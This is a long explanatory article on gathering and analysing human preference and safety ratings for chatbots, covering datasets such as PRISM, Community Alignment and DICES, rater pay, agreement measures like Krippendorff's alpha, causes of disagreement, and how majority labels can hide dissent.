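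These participants had twice agreed to rate chatbots for money, and about two-thirds of the original group did not take part again. People who dislike having their preferences recorded were probably less likely to return, so the general public may be less accepting than this group. The survey also asked only about personalising an AI for the respondent. Someone happy for a chatbot to learn from their ratings may still not want those ratings published.

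### Pay and control

Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM participants £9 an hour in 2023, which they describe as a fair living wage, for a task that took 70 minutes on average. *PRISM-X*, the follow-up, paid £12 an hour in 2025 for an average of 52 minutes. Both rates were below the main minimum wage for UK employees, which was £10.42 during the first study and £12.21 during the follow-up. The same rates were worth more to participants in South Africa or Mexico.

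Recruiting PRISM's participants cost about £14,850, or 22p per scored response. People who rate replies while using an ordinary chatbot are usually unpaid.

Kirk and colleagues raise a broader objection, that participation in projects like theirs remains "thin". Raters give their opinions but have no power over how companies' models behave, and they don't normally share in the profits from models their feedback improves. A project can also advertise its diverse participants to make a product look more democratic than it is.

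In the project's defence, participants accepted a clearly described task for a stated payment, and many wrote to tell the researchers that they had enjoyed it or learned from it. Kirk and colleagues regard the dataset as a public good, and free access helps researchers who could not afford to collect such data themselves. But it doesn't answer the complaint about profit, because companies that can afford to train large models also get the data for free and are best placed to make money from it.

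Sharing some of that money wouldn't require enormous sums. With £150,000, a company could give each of PRISM's participants £100, roughly ten times what they earned from the study. Raters could also have more control, for instance by voting on which uses of the dataset to allow. After two years, 530 people returned, which shows that researchers can reach many raters again.

Paying raters later or giving them votes would require someone to keep a record of which code belongs to which person, as withdrawal does. Anyone who stole that record could identify every rater. Storing it with a separate organisation, such as the recruitment platform, would reduce the risk, because a thief would then need both the platform's records and the dataset.

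## Designing the rating task

Raters can reveal a preference only if the candidate responses differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, everyone has to pick a secular reply, and the two groups look the same in the data even if more raters are recruited or their identities are stored.

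### Do ordinary replies cover what people want?

The researchers surveyed 15,000 people to find out how common this problem is. The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked the best of four replies.

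Most of the replies varied along one of two axes taken from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. Each set had a reply from each end of an axis, a balanced reply, and the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Participants scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one. A participant's position on each axis was their average score.

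The researchers then had 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply and scored it on the same scale. On replies the researchers had labelled themselves, it matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the axis and language. People's scores were widely spread in every country, but the models' English answers nearly all fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers took the lowest model score on each axis and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

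That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because it ignores every choice of the default Llama reply. Participants picked that reply 61% of the time in the US, 35% in India, and somewhere in between in the other countries, which means many had found an ordinary answer they liked. Ignoring those choices also leaves little data per person. The average American saw about 14 prompts on the two axes and rejected the default on five or six, or about three per axis. People who made three random choices on each axis would score at or above the midpoint on both about 40% of the time. The 41% figure alone therefore can't show that participants held stable, differing values.

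The researchers left the default out because it usually leaned the same way as one of the other replies, which gave that side two chances of being picked. When they put it back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, though many stayed on the survival side. The replies on offer therefore affect which values a survey appears to find. Scores also varied much more within countries than between them, so writing a separate set of replies for each country would not solve the problem.

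### Asking one model for differing replies

Developers usually produce candidate replies by running one model several times with some randomness, or by running several models. On the survey's prompts, a set of four ordinary replies from one model included a reply expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time, averaged across the models. More randomness didn't reliably help, because a model can vary its wording without varying the values it expresses.

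Using several models may not help much either. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 models each wrote 50 responses to "Write a metaphor about time". The responses formed two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave identical answers when asked for a social media motto. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

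For Community Alignment, the researchers instead told a single model to write several replies at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. On the survey's prompts, 60% of sets included a traditional reply and 53% a survival reply, although the instruction mentioned neither. In one example, a user says they are procrastinating and want to chat. GPT-4o's four ordinary replies all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one reply suggested trying five minutes of work, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

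The researchers next tested whether a model could learn a preference from each of three sets of replies to PRISM's opening prompts: ordinary replies from one Llama model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and differing replies from the same Llama model. GPT-4o acted as the rater and chose the reply closest to one of the four values. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices using several methods, including DPO. GPT-4o then judged whether each trained model's replies expressed the value better than the same model's replies before training. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

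When the smaller Llama was trained on traditional values with DPO, its win rate was 49% with ordinary replies from one model, 56% with PRISM's replies and 81% with differing replies. The paper summarises its fine-tuning results as a rise from close to chance to around 70–90%. Most results fit that summary, but ordinary replies sometimes produced win rates as high as 68%. Differing replies helped least with secular-rational values, where win rates reached only 55% to 70%, perhaps because the models already leaned that way.

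Using GPT-4o as the rater limits what the experiment shows, because real people weigh their values against accuracy, length and tone, and they change their minds. GPT-4o also judged the results, so a model could win by matching GPT-4o's version of traditional values rather than one a religious person would recognise. The failure with ordinary replies is still informative, since a rater that applies only one criterion should be easy to learn from. The success with differing replies is weaker evidence because it covers only two axes and doesn't show that human preferences would be as easy to learn.

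Making replies differ may also make them worse, because a model told to represent diverse values may exaggerate them and leave raters to choose between caricatures. That might partly explain why Americans picked the default so often in the survey. Community Alignment offers some protection by including one default reply in the first turn of each conversation.

Another option is to let raters write what they would have wanted. The researchers did this with about 200 people per country in a smaller study before the survey. Writing can reveal preferences that no candidate expressed, but it takes longer than clicking.

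### What Community Alignment contains

The finished dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, a rater picked the best of four replies. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies. Raters had instructions to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value, whereas InstructGPT's raters judged on behalf of others.

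Raters had to complete ten practice conversations before they started. Some of these contained attention tests, in which only one reply was relevant to the prompt. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Auditors also graded raters' written reasons, which had to be in English, so the checks may have excluded some careful people who write English poorly.

### Choices, scores, rankings and reasons

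When a rater picks the best of four responses, the developer gets three pairs to train on, the winner against each of the others. Ranking all four gives six pairs. Neither format records how much better one response is than another, and a single careless click can produce several wrong pairs.

Many developers ask raters whether their preferred response is slightly or much better than the other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often discard this information before training the reward model and keep only which response the rater preferred.

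The strength of a preference may also indicate how reliable it is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better (46 comparisons) and 59% when they had called it slightly better (29 comparisons). With so few comparisons, the gap could be chance. The researchers then tested models only on "much better" judgements, which gives a cleaner test but leaves out close calls, where personal taste may matter most.

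Scores record the strength of a preference, and more of them are now public. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that HelpSteer2, which at first published only combined scores, has since released the individual scores.

A rater who scores one response in isolation can miss subtle differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, points out that comparisons can instead magnify trivial differences in tone or style. Comparisons can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the winner can depend on which other responses are included. PRISM's raters scored replies that they could see side by side, which combines some of the strengths of both formats.

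Participants in *PRISM-X* used a single session to talk to four models, score each conversation from 0 to 100 and rank the models. The scores and rankings gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. The scores also showed a difference of about 1.5 points between the two most popular models, while the rankings showed no detectable difference. Participants' behaviour was a poor guide to their preferences. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

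*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a thumbs up or down can be cheaper to collect than a comparison, and proposes using both.

Written explanations can distinguish people who make the same choice for different reasons. One Community Alignment rater liked a reply for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. A developer could use this explanation to guess what the rater would like in other conversations, which is hard to do from the choice alone. However, explanations take time to write and are harder to train on than choices. People may also give whatever reason sounds sensible, especially if an auditor will grade it. In Community Alignment, people who judged replies in Hindi had to explain their choices in English. PRISM generally collected one comment per conversation, so comments are hard to match to particular choices.

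### Who writes the prompts

When raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM, the data show what people want to talk about, but nearly every prompt has only one rater. If one person gives a reply about abortion a low score and another gives a reply about recipes a high score, the difference could come from the subject, the reply or the person.

Fixed prompts remove this ambiguity because many people judge the same replies, but the researchers choose the subjects. Llama generated Community Alignment's 1,146 fixed prompts in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages. The researchers instructed Llama to avoid politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and human rights, so the part of the dataset best suited to measuring disagreement leaves out several subjects on which people disagree strongly. People may also apply different standards to a question they would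 never have asked.

Community Alignment opens some conversations with a fixed prompt and others with the rater's own, and the rater writes every later prompt. Only the opening turns can therefore have many raters. A researcher could also collect prompts from some raters and show a selection to the rest, which would keep subjects that people care about. The people who wrote those prompts would have to agree to share them.

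### The main datasets compared

Two other datasets have many raters per item. In DICES-350, 123 people labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In Jiang and colleagues' Infinity-Chat, 25 people judged each of 750 responses and 500 pairs. For contrast, the table also includes Anthropic's HH, an older public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness that doesn't identify its raters.

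| Dataset | Raters | Judgements per rater | Raters per item | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 115 | About 1,470 on average | 1 | Choices between two responses, without rater identifiers |
| PRISM | 1,396 | About 49 on average | 1, with rare exceptions | Scores from 1 to 100, comments and a profile survey |
| PRISM-X | 530 | About 128 on average | 1 | Choices, rankings, scores and willingness to pay |
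| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 67 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts, 1 for raters' own prompts | Best of four replies, with reasons for 44% of choices |
| Infinity-Chat | At least 25 | At most 1,250 | 25 | Scores from 1 to 5, and choices between two responses with strength |
| DICES-350 | 123 | 350 conversations | 123 | Safety labels on 16 aspects of each conversation |

### Spending 30,000 judgements

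Suppose a researcher can afford 30,000 judgements. The best way to spend them depends on the question.

With 100 raters on each of 300 items, the researcher can measure how divided people are about each item. If a share $p$ of the population objects to an item and $n$ randomly chosen people judge it, the standard error, or typical size of the error in the estimate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

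If 30% of people object, the standard error of the estimated share is about 20 percentage points with 5 raters, 9 with 25 and 5 with 100. With 100 raters, the estimate will usually fall between about 20% and 40%.

With 5 raters on each of 6,000 items, the researcher can cover many more topics. This design suits training a model on pooled data or measuring a model's average performance, but its results for single items are unreliable. If 30% of people object to an item, there is a 17% chance that none of the five raters will object and a 16% chance that at least three will.

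With 1,500 people making 20 judgements each, the researcher can study individuals, but only roughly. An estimate of how often someone prefers the blunter of two replies would have a standard error of up to 0.11. With 67 judgements, the median in Community Alignment, it would be at most 0.06.

One dataset can sometimes serve two of these purposes, because the number of people times the judgements each makes equals the number of items times the raters per item. If 1,500 people each judge 20 items from a shared pool of 300, every item gets 100 raters, but sharing the pool means that people can't write their own prompts.

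The researcher could also get 100 raters per item by having the same 100 people judge all 300 items. That would reveal a lot about those 100 people. But if they happened to take offence unusually easily, all 300 estimates would tend to be too high.

### More items or more raters?

Recent studies give conflicting advice on whether to pay for more items or more raters per item, largely because they measure different things. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran simulations based on five existing datasets. They compared two simulated models, one that labelled items just as people do and one that was less accurate, and looked for the fewest human labels needed to tell them apart reliably. One rater per item was often best when the test compared the models with the majority's label, but more than ten usually worked better when it compared them with the full spread of people's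 labels. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

The simulations may overstate the value of extra raters. In the one based on DICES, 500 labels were enough to compare the spread of opinion with 80 raters per item, which leaves only about six items. That works in a simulation that draws every item from the same distribution, but six real conversations would miss most subjects. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not checked their results by collecting new data.

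The simulations also treated every label as independent, although one person normally labels many items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real data with rater identifiers. One dataset contained social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. When the researchers kept those batches together, the number of labels needed to compare models with the majority rose from 500 to 2,500, because 20 labels from one harsh rater provide less information than one label each from 20 people.

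Other studies favour rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict how a group of people will label an item, found in all 15 comparisons that spreading labels across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items. A second extra label on an item improved predictions less than half as much as the first extra label.

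The number of raters needed also depends on what a model should learn. Kohli, in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on a dataset in which 100 people had judged how the sentences in each pair relate. About ten raters per item gave most of the possible improvement in matching the spread of labels, but the models needed 20 to 50 raters per item to learn which items people disagree about.

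All of these studies measure items or compare models, so they don't show how many judgements a developer needs from each person to personalise a model. A developer who wants to measure items and also personalise a model could split each person's work. Each of 1,500 people could judge ten items from a shared pool of 150, which gives every item 100 raters, and then ten replies to prompts of their own. But this leaves only ten judgements per person for comparing raters on the same items.

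## Measuring disagreement and finding its causes

When several raters have judged the same items, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of judgements that match. This share can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each call 5 of 100 replies offensive, but they flag only one reply in common. They agree on 92 replies, mainly because both found almost everything inoffensive. Measures of inter-rater reliability correct for this by counting only agreement beyond chance.

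### Krippendorff's alpha

Many papers on rating datasets report Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were randomly assigned to the items. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree as much as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less than chance.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people label each of ten items 0 or 1. A 1 could mean "offensive".

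| Items | Meg's answer | Owen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

Meg and Owen differ on four items out of ten, so $D_o$ is 0.4. Their 20 answers consist of 14 zeros and 6 ones. $D_e$ is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the 20 differ, which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. They match on 60% of items, but this is little better than chance. For the two raters who agreed on 92 replies out of 100, alpha is 0.16.

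Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing data. For numerical scores, researchers usually measure disagreement as the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. In another of Krippendorff's examples, alpha is 0.743 if all mismatches count equally but 0.849 with squared differences, so alphas from two datasets are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

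Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and treat conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8 as tentative. Datasets of subjective judgements have much lower alphas. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports an alpha of 0.29 for POPQUORN, in which 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, report 0.24 for DIVE, a dataset about harm in AI-generated images, although they deliberately chose images that people had already disagreed about.

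The usual thresholds for alpha suit tasks in which trained readers apply one set of rules, such as sorting news articles by topic. In those tasks, a low alpha means that the readers or the rules have failed. With preferences, it may just mean that people want different things, and alpha can't show which explanation is right. Alpha is about 0 in both of the hypothetical towns described earlier, the divided one and the indifferent one.

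### Agreement within and across groups

A researcher who suspects that certain raters think alike can test this directly. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compare the agreement among a group's members with the agreement between members and everyone else. The ratio is the group association index:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement across groups}}$$

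One index divides agreement within a group by agreement across groups. Alpha can measure the first, and a version of alpha that compares only pairs of raters from different groups can measure the second. If alpha is 0.30 among women and 0.24 for pairs of one woman and one man, the index for women is 0.30 / 0.24, or 1.25, which means women agree with each other somewhat more than they agree with men. An index of about 1 suggests that the grouping has little to do with how people rate. An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, perhaps because some other trait divides them. In DIVE, the index ranged from 0.83 to 1.39 across demographic groups.

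The index is a ratio, so it does not show the level of agreement; 0.80 within groups and 0.64 across them also gives 1.25. It is undefined when agreement across groups is zero and misleading when that agreement is negative. If half the raters always prefer the blunter of two replies and half always prefer the gentler one, alpha is 1 within each half and −1 across them. The index is then −1, even though the grouping explains all the disagreement. Researchers should report agreement within and across groups alongside the index.

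A high index can also arise by chance. Ordinary significance tests assume that judgements are independent, but each rater supplies many of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues keep each person's ratings together, shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculate the index many times. If few shuffles produce a value as extreme as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing 40 groups at the 5% level would still produce about two false positives on average, so they also report which results remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

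### Six causes of disagreement

Neither measure explains why people disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from inattention, mistakes and unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. Researchers can reduce noise by improving the task, but they should record and study signal. To tell the two apart, researchers need a more detailed list of causes and some evidence for each.

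| Cause | Example | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater clicks without reading | The rater gives a different answer when the same item comes up again |
| An unclear question | A user asks about Mercury, which could be the planet or the metal | Raters agree more after the researcher rewrites the question |
| Missing context | Two doctors assume different ages for a patient | Raters agree more after the researcher supplies the missing fact |
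| Different readings of a policy | Raters differ on whether half an answer counts as a refusal | Raters' written reasons interpret the rule differently, and clearer instructions bring them together |
| Different experience | One rater recognises a stereotype that others have never met | Written reasons mention it, and other raters may change their minds after reading them |
| Different values or tastes | Raters understand a reply in the same way but want different things | The disagreement remains when many people judge the same reply to a fixed prompt, judge it again later and read each other's reasons |

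None of these tests is conclusive. When people in the small study repeated their comparisons after three days, they reversed about a third of them. Some may have been careless, but others may have liked both responses about equally. A rater can also seem consistent just by remembering their earlier answer.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagreed in two preference datasets. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Response length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. For example, one user told the chatbot to pretend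 to be a database server. One reply introduced itself as a server and the other imitated the server's command line, both of which are fair readings of the request.

Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. But identifying the causes is partly a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 disagreements from each dataset, their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 and 0.62.

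In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 doctors' judgements of whether an AI's answer met a stated criterion. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a 20% chance to 39%. Questions on which medicine has no settled answer produced no more disagreement than clear ones. This suggests that supplying missing details would reduce disagreement, but only somewhat, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

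People who interpret labelling guidelines differently can appear to have different opinions. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), people labelled replies from Llama 2, and the researchers wrote the guidelines only after part of the labelling was done. In 93 cases, one person labelled a reply a partial answer and another labelled it a failure to answer. The two people in each case may have had the same opinion of the reply but drawn the line between the labels in different places.

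In one example from the same study, raters' experience affected their labels. A reply said that a man named Tanaka was too busy working as a ninja to visit Lebanon. A rater with an East Asian background marked it as harmful, but a North African rater did not. The researchers learned about this kind of disagreement by talking to the raters, because the labels alone didn't reveal it.

### When people ask the same question

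PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, but some happened to write almost the same one. Fourteen people, seven of them religious, asked whether God exists, and their wording differed only in capitalisation and one grammatical error. Kirk and colleagues searched the dataset for similar cases where the replies were also nearly identical, and found 124 sets, averaging about three people each. The highest and lowest scores in a set differed by 36 points on average, which means that much of the disagreement remains even when the prompt and reply barely change.

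These data can't show that religion explains the scores for replies about God. Each person saw replies from at most four of the 21 models, so few of the fourteen people scored the same reply. All fourteen also chose to ask about God, so they may not be typical of religious or irreligious people.

Raters disagreed widely even about greetings. Eight people typed "hello" and received the same one-line offer of help, but their scores ranged from 21 to 100. Differences in moral values are unlikely to explain this. Some raters may save high scores for exceptional replies, while others give them to anything satisfactory. Raters also scored each reply beside others that varied from person to person, and a dull greeting may look better next to a bad one.

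### Splitting the variation

A multilevel model, also called a mixed-effects model, can separate a generous rater from a good reply. It treats each score as a sum:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + g_{k(j)} + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s score for item $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The item part $a_i$ is how far the item tends to score above or below average. The group part $g_{k(j)}$ is how far the rater's group $k(j)$ tends to score above or below average, and the rater part $b_j$ is how far the rater differs from the rest of the group. The residual $e_{ij}$ is what remains.

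Suppose the average score is 60, one reply scores 10 points below average, and older raters score 2 points above average. One older rater usually scores 8 points below other older raters. The model predicts that this rater will score the reply 60 − 10 + 2 − 8, or 44. If the actual score is 59, the residual is 15. The model estimates how much each part varies across the dataset and expresses it as a share of the total variation. It also moves estimates for raters with few judgements towards their group's average, because three low scores may be due to chance.

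Ignoring differences between raters and between items can create false findings about groups. If one harsh woman supplies 300 judgements, a simple regression treats them as independent evidence about women. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), gender had no significant effect on how people labelled tweets once the model allowed for differences between raters and between tweets.

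Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 15.8% of the variation in HealthBench to the criterion, 2.4% to the doctor and 81.8% to the residual. The 2.4% means that few doctors were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Two doctors who pass the same share of answers may still pass different ones, so the low figure doesn't show that doctors are interchangeable.

The large residual includes ordinary variation in the quality of answers as well as disagreement, because the model has no separate term for each case. For yes-or-no judgements, the variance within a case is half the chance that two judgements differ. Two doctors judging the same case differed about 22% of the time, so disagreement accounts for a variance of roughly 0.11, or about 61% of the total of 0.18.

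That 61% still includes both each doctor's settled view of a case and day-to-day inconsistency. To separate the two, the same doctor has to judge the same case twice. If the residuals from the two occasions correlated at 0.6, about 60% of the residual variance would be stable and 40% would be inconsistency.

Research outside AI shows that personal reactions can follow patterns. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analysed about 20,000 people's ratings of things such as faces, artworks and jokes. Given 10 to 20 judgements from a new person, a model could usually predict their other judgements better than the population average did. The improvement was often small. For facial attractiveness, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.590 to 0.622.

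With faces, people mostly valued the same features but gave them different weight. With artworks, most people shared a preference between abstract and figurative art, but 28% had the opposite preference, so the average pointed the wrong way for them. That share was much smaller when a different group judged the same works. A rater term such as $b_j$ can't represent a reversal, because it only shifts all of a person's scores up or down by the same amount. A developer who expects reversals needs a model in which the effect of a reply's features varies from person to person.

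### How much demographics explain

Higashi's model learned what people liked, but the profiles it built did not reveal their demographic traits. Studies of text ratings similarly find that such traits explain little. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted multilevel models to ten datasets of judgements of qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Raters' recorded characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, even though some datasets included attitudes as well as demographics. A longer questionnaire may help a little. In *iNews* (2025), 47 personal variables explained 15.2% of the variation in how strongly people reacted to news posts.

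Personal characteristics can predict some answers well. Hu and Collier found that these characteristics explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they had voted for president in 2012. But that was one question, closely linked to political attitudes, whereas a rater may judge hundreds of unrelated texts.

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only at variation between people judging the same item. Across three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of this variation. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

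These results are compatible with real differences between groups. In POPQUORN, Black raters scored comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White raters did on a five-point scale, after adjusting for which comments they saw. But Hu and Collier estimate that all the recorded demographic traits together explain only 2.9% of the variation in those ratings.

Two groups can differ reliably even when group membership is a poor predictor of what any one person thinks. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another equally large group object to a reply. In a survey of 1,000 people from each group, this gap would be more than four times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But guessing whether a person objects from their group would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Group membership explains just 1% of the variance (0.05² / 0.25).

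The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern in group averages also holds for the group's individual members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tests whether knowing raters' demographic groups helps to predict their individual judgements of toxic content. Adding components for each demographic group to a model that already represented individual raters did not significantly improve its predictions.

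In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model to predict individual ratings in five datasets. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, but giving it an arbitrary ID number for each rater helped much more. Adding the demographic details to the ID number made little difference. For raters who were not in the training data, neither improved predictions over using the text alone. The demographic details had mainly helped with raters whose combination of traits was unique, which suggests that the model was using the profile as another ID number.

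Newer models have the same difficulty with individuals. Wang and colleagues prompted nine models to predict whether a person would find a text offensive. Average accuracy, weighting offensive and inoffensive labels equally, was 58.7% without a demographic profile and 58.8% when the models had one and reasoned about it. The profiles helped more with predicting the share of all raters who would object, where the average squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Wang and colleagues explain that individual quirks cancel out in an average, which makes small group effects easier to see. Part of the improvement may simply be because a model without profiles has little information to distinguish one rater from another, so its answers vary little and its predicted share tends towards 0% or 100%.

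Low percentages across a whole dataset can also hide strong reactions to a few items. If a group objects strongly to 2% of comments and agrees with everyone else about the rest, group membership will explain almost none of the overall variation in ratings, but a developer deciding what to do about those comments still needs to know about the objections. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a rater's background matters most when the text concerns their own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. Hu and Collier's model did not allow a trait's effect to vary with the text.

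### Removing bad raters without removing dissent

Developers usually remove raters who appear careless, and some checks can identify them without considering their opinions. One check looks for raters who choose between two long replies within a second, which is too little time to read them. Another looks for raters who choose the left-hand reply fifty times in a row when the software randomises the order, since no sincere preference would produce that pattern. Questions with an obvious right answer also help, provided that people of every background would find the answer obvious.

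Even these checks can flag sincere raters. Someone who labels every item harmful may not be reading, or may sincerely find them all harmful if the researcher chose items likely to cause offence. Fast readers may fail a check that sets a strict minimum time. Rastogi and colleagues kept the raters who failed DIVE's attention checks in the published dataset but left them out of the main results, so other researchers can test whether excluding them changes the findings.

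Removing people because they disagree with the majority is much riskier. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) uses the CrowdTruth quality score, which is based on how much a rater agrees with the others. CrowdTruth makes some allowance for ambiguous items, but someone who dissents where everyone else sees no ambiguity will still get a low score.

Suppose 100 people judge a set of jokes about religion. Eighty never object and 20 always do. Each objector agrees with 19 of the other 99 raters, or 19%. A person clicking at random would agree with the others about half the time. A filter that removed raters in order of lowest agreement would therefore remove every objector before the random clicker.

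If those jokes were only a quarter of the items and all attentive raters agreed about the rest, the objectors' overall agreement would rise to about 80% while the random clicker's would stay near 50%, so the filter would work as intended. Agreement with others is therefore a reasonable test of attention on items that nearly everyone judges alike, but a bad one on contested items.

Developers can lose the same information by removing items instead of people. HelpSteer2's original release left out samples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to restore those samples to study them.

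Asking raters to judge some items twice is fairer to dissenters, because someone with an unusual but settled opinion will usually give the same answer both times. But removing highly inconsistent raters can still change the majority's verdict, as the PluriHarms study showed. Filtering may also do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying doctors, the overall disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

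## What disagreement means for safety labels

Developers use safety labels to train chatbots, build filters that block harmful text and test new models before release. They usually make a label by asking three to five raters whether a reply is safe and keeping the majority's answer. When people disagree about a reply, its label can depend on which of them the developer asked.

Suppose that one group makes up a quarter of the population and 60% of its members object to a reply, while 20% of everyone else objects. Overall, 30% of people object (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2). If the developer draws five raters from a population in which a share $p$ objects, the chance that at least three of the five will object is

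$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a majority of 25 raters.

| Where the raters come from | Share who object | Chance that 5 raters label it unsafe | Chance that 25 raters label it unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| The group that objects most | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

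Even when the developer draws five raters from the whole population, 24% of panels (0.75⁵) contain nobody from the group that objects most. Using 25 raters makes the label more repeatable, but panels drawn from different groups still give opposite labels. A representative panel of 25 will almost always label the reply safe, and the label won't show that 30% of people object.

### Chatbot conversations in DICES

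*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) measures how much people's safety judgements vary. It uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. For DICES-350, 123 raters in the US each judged the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 gave 36,400 overall judgements, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

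Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. A single "yes" made a rater's overall judgement "unsafe", whether the reply promoted a brand or incited hatred. Two raters who both judged a reply unsafe may therefore have objected to different things.

Some ethnic groups had more internal agreement than others, but their ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters had the largest share of people choosing the most popular answer, a measure that does not correct for chance.

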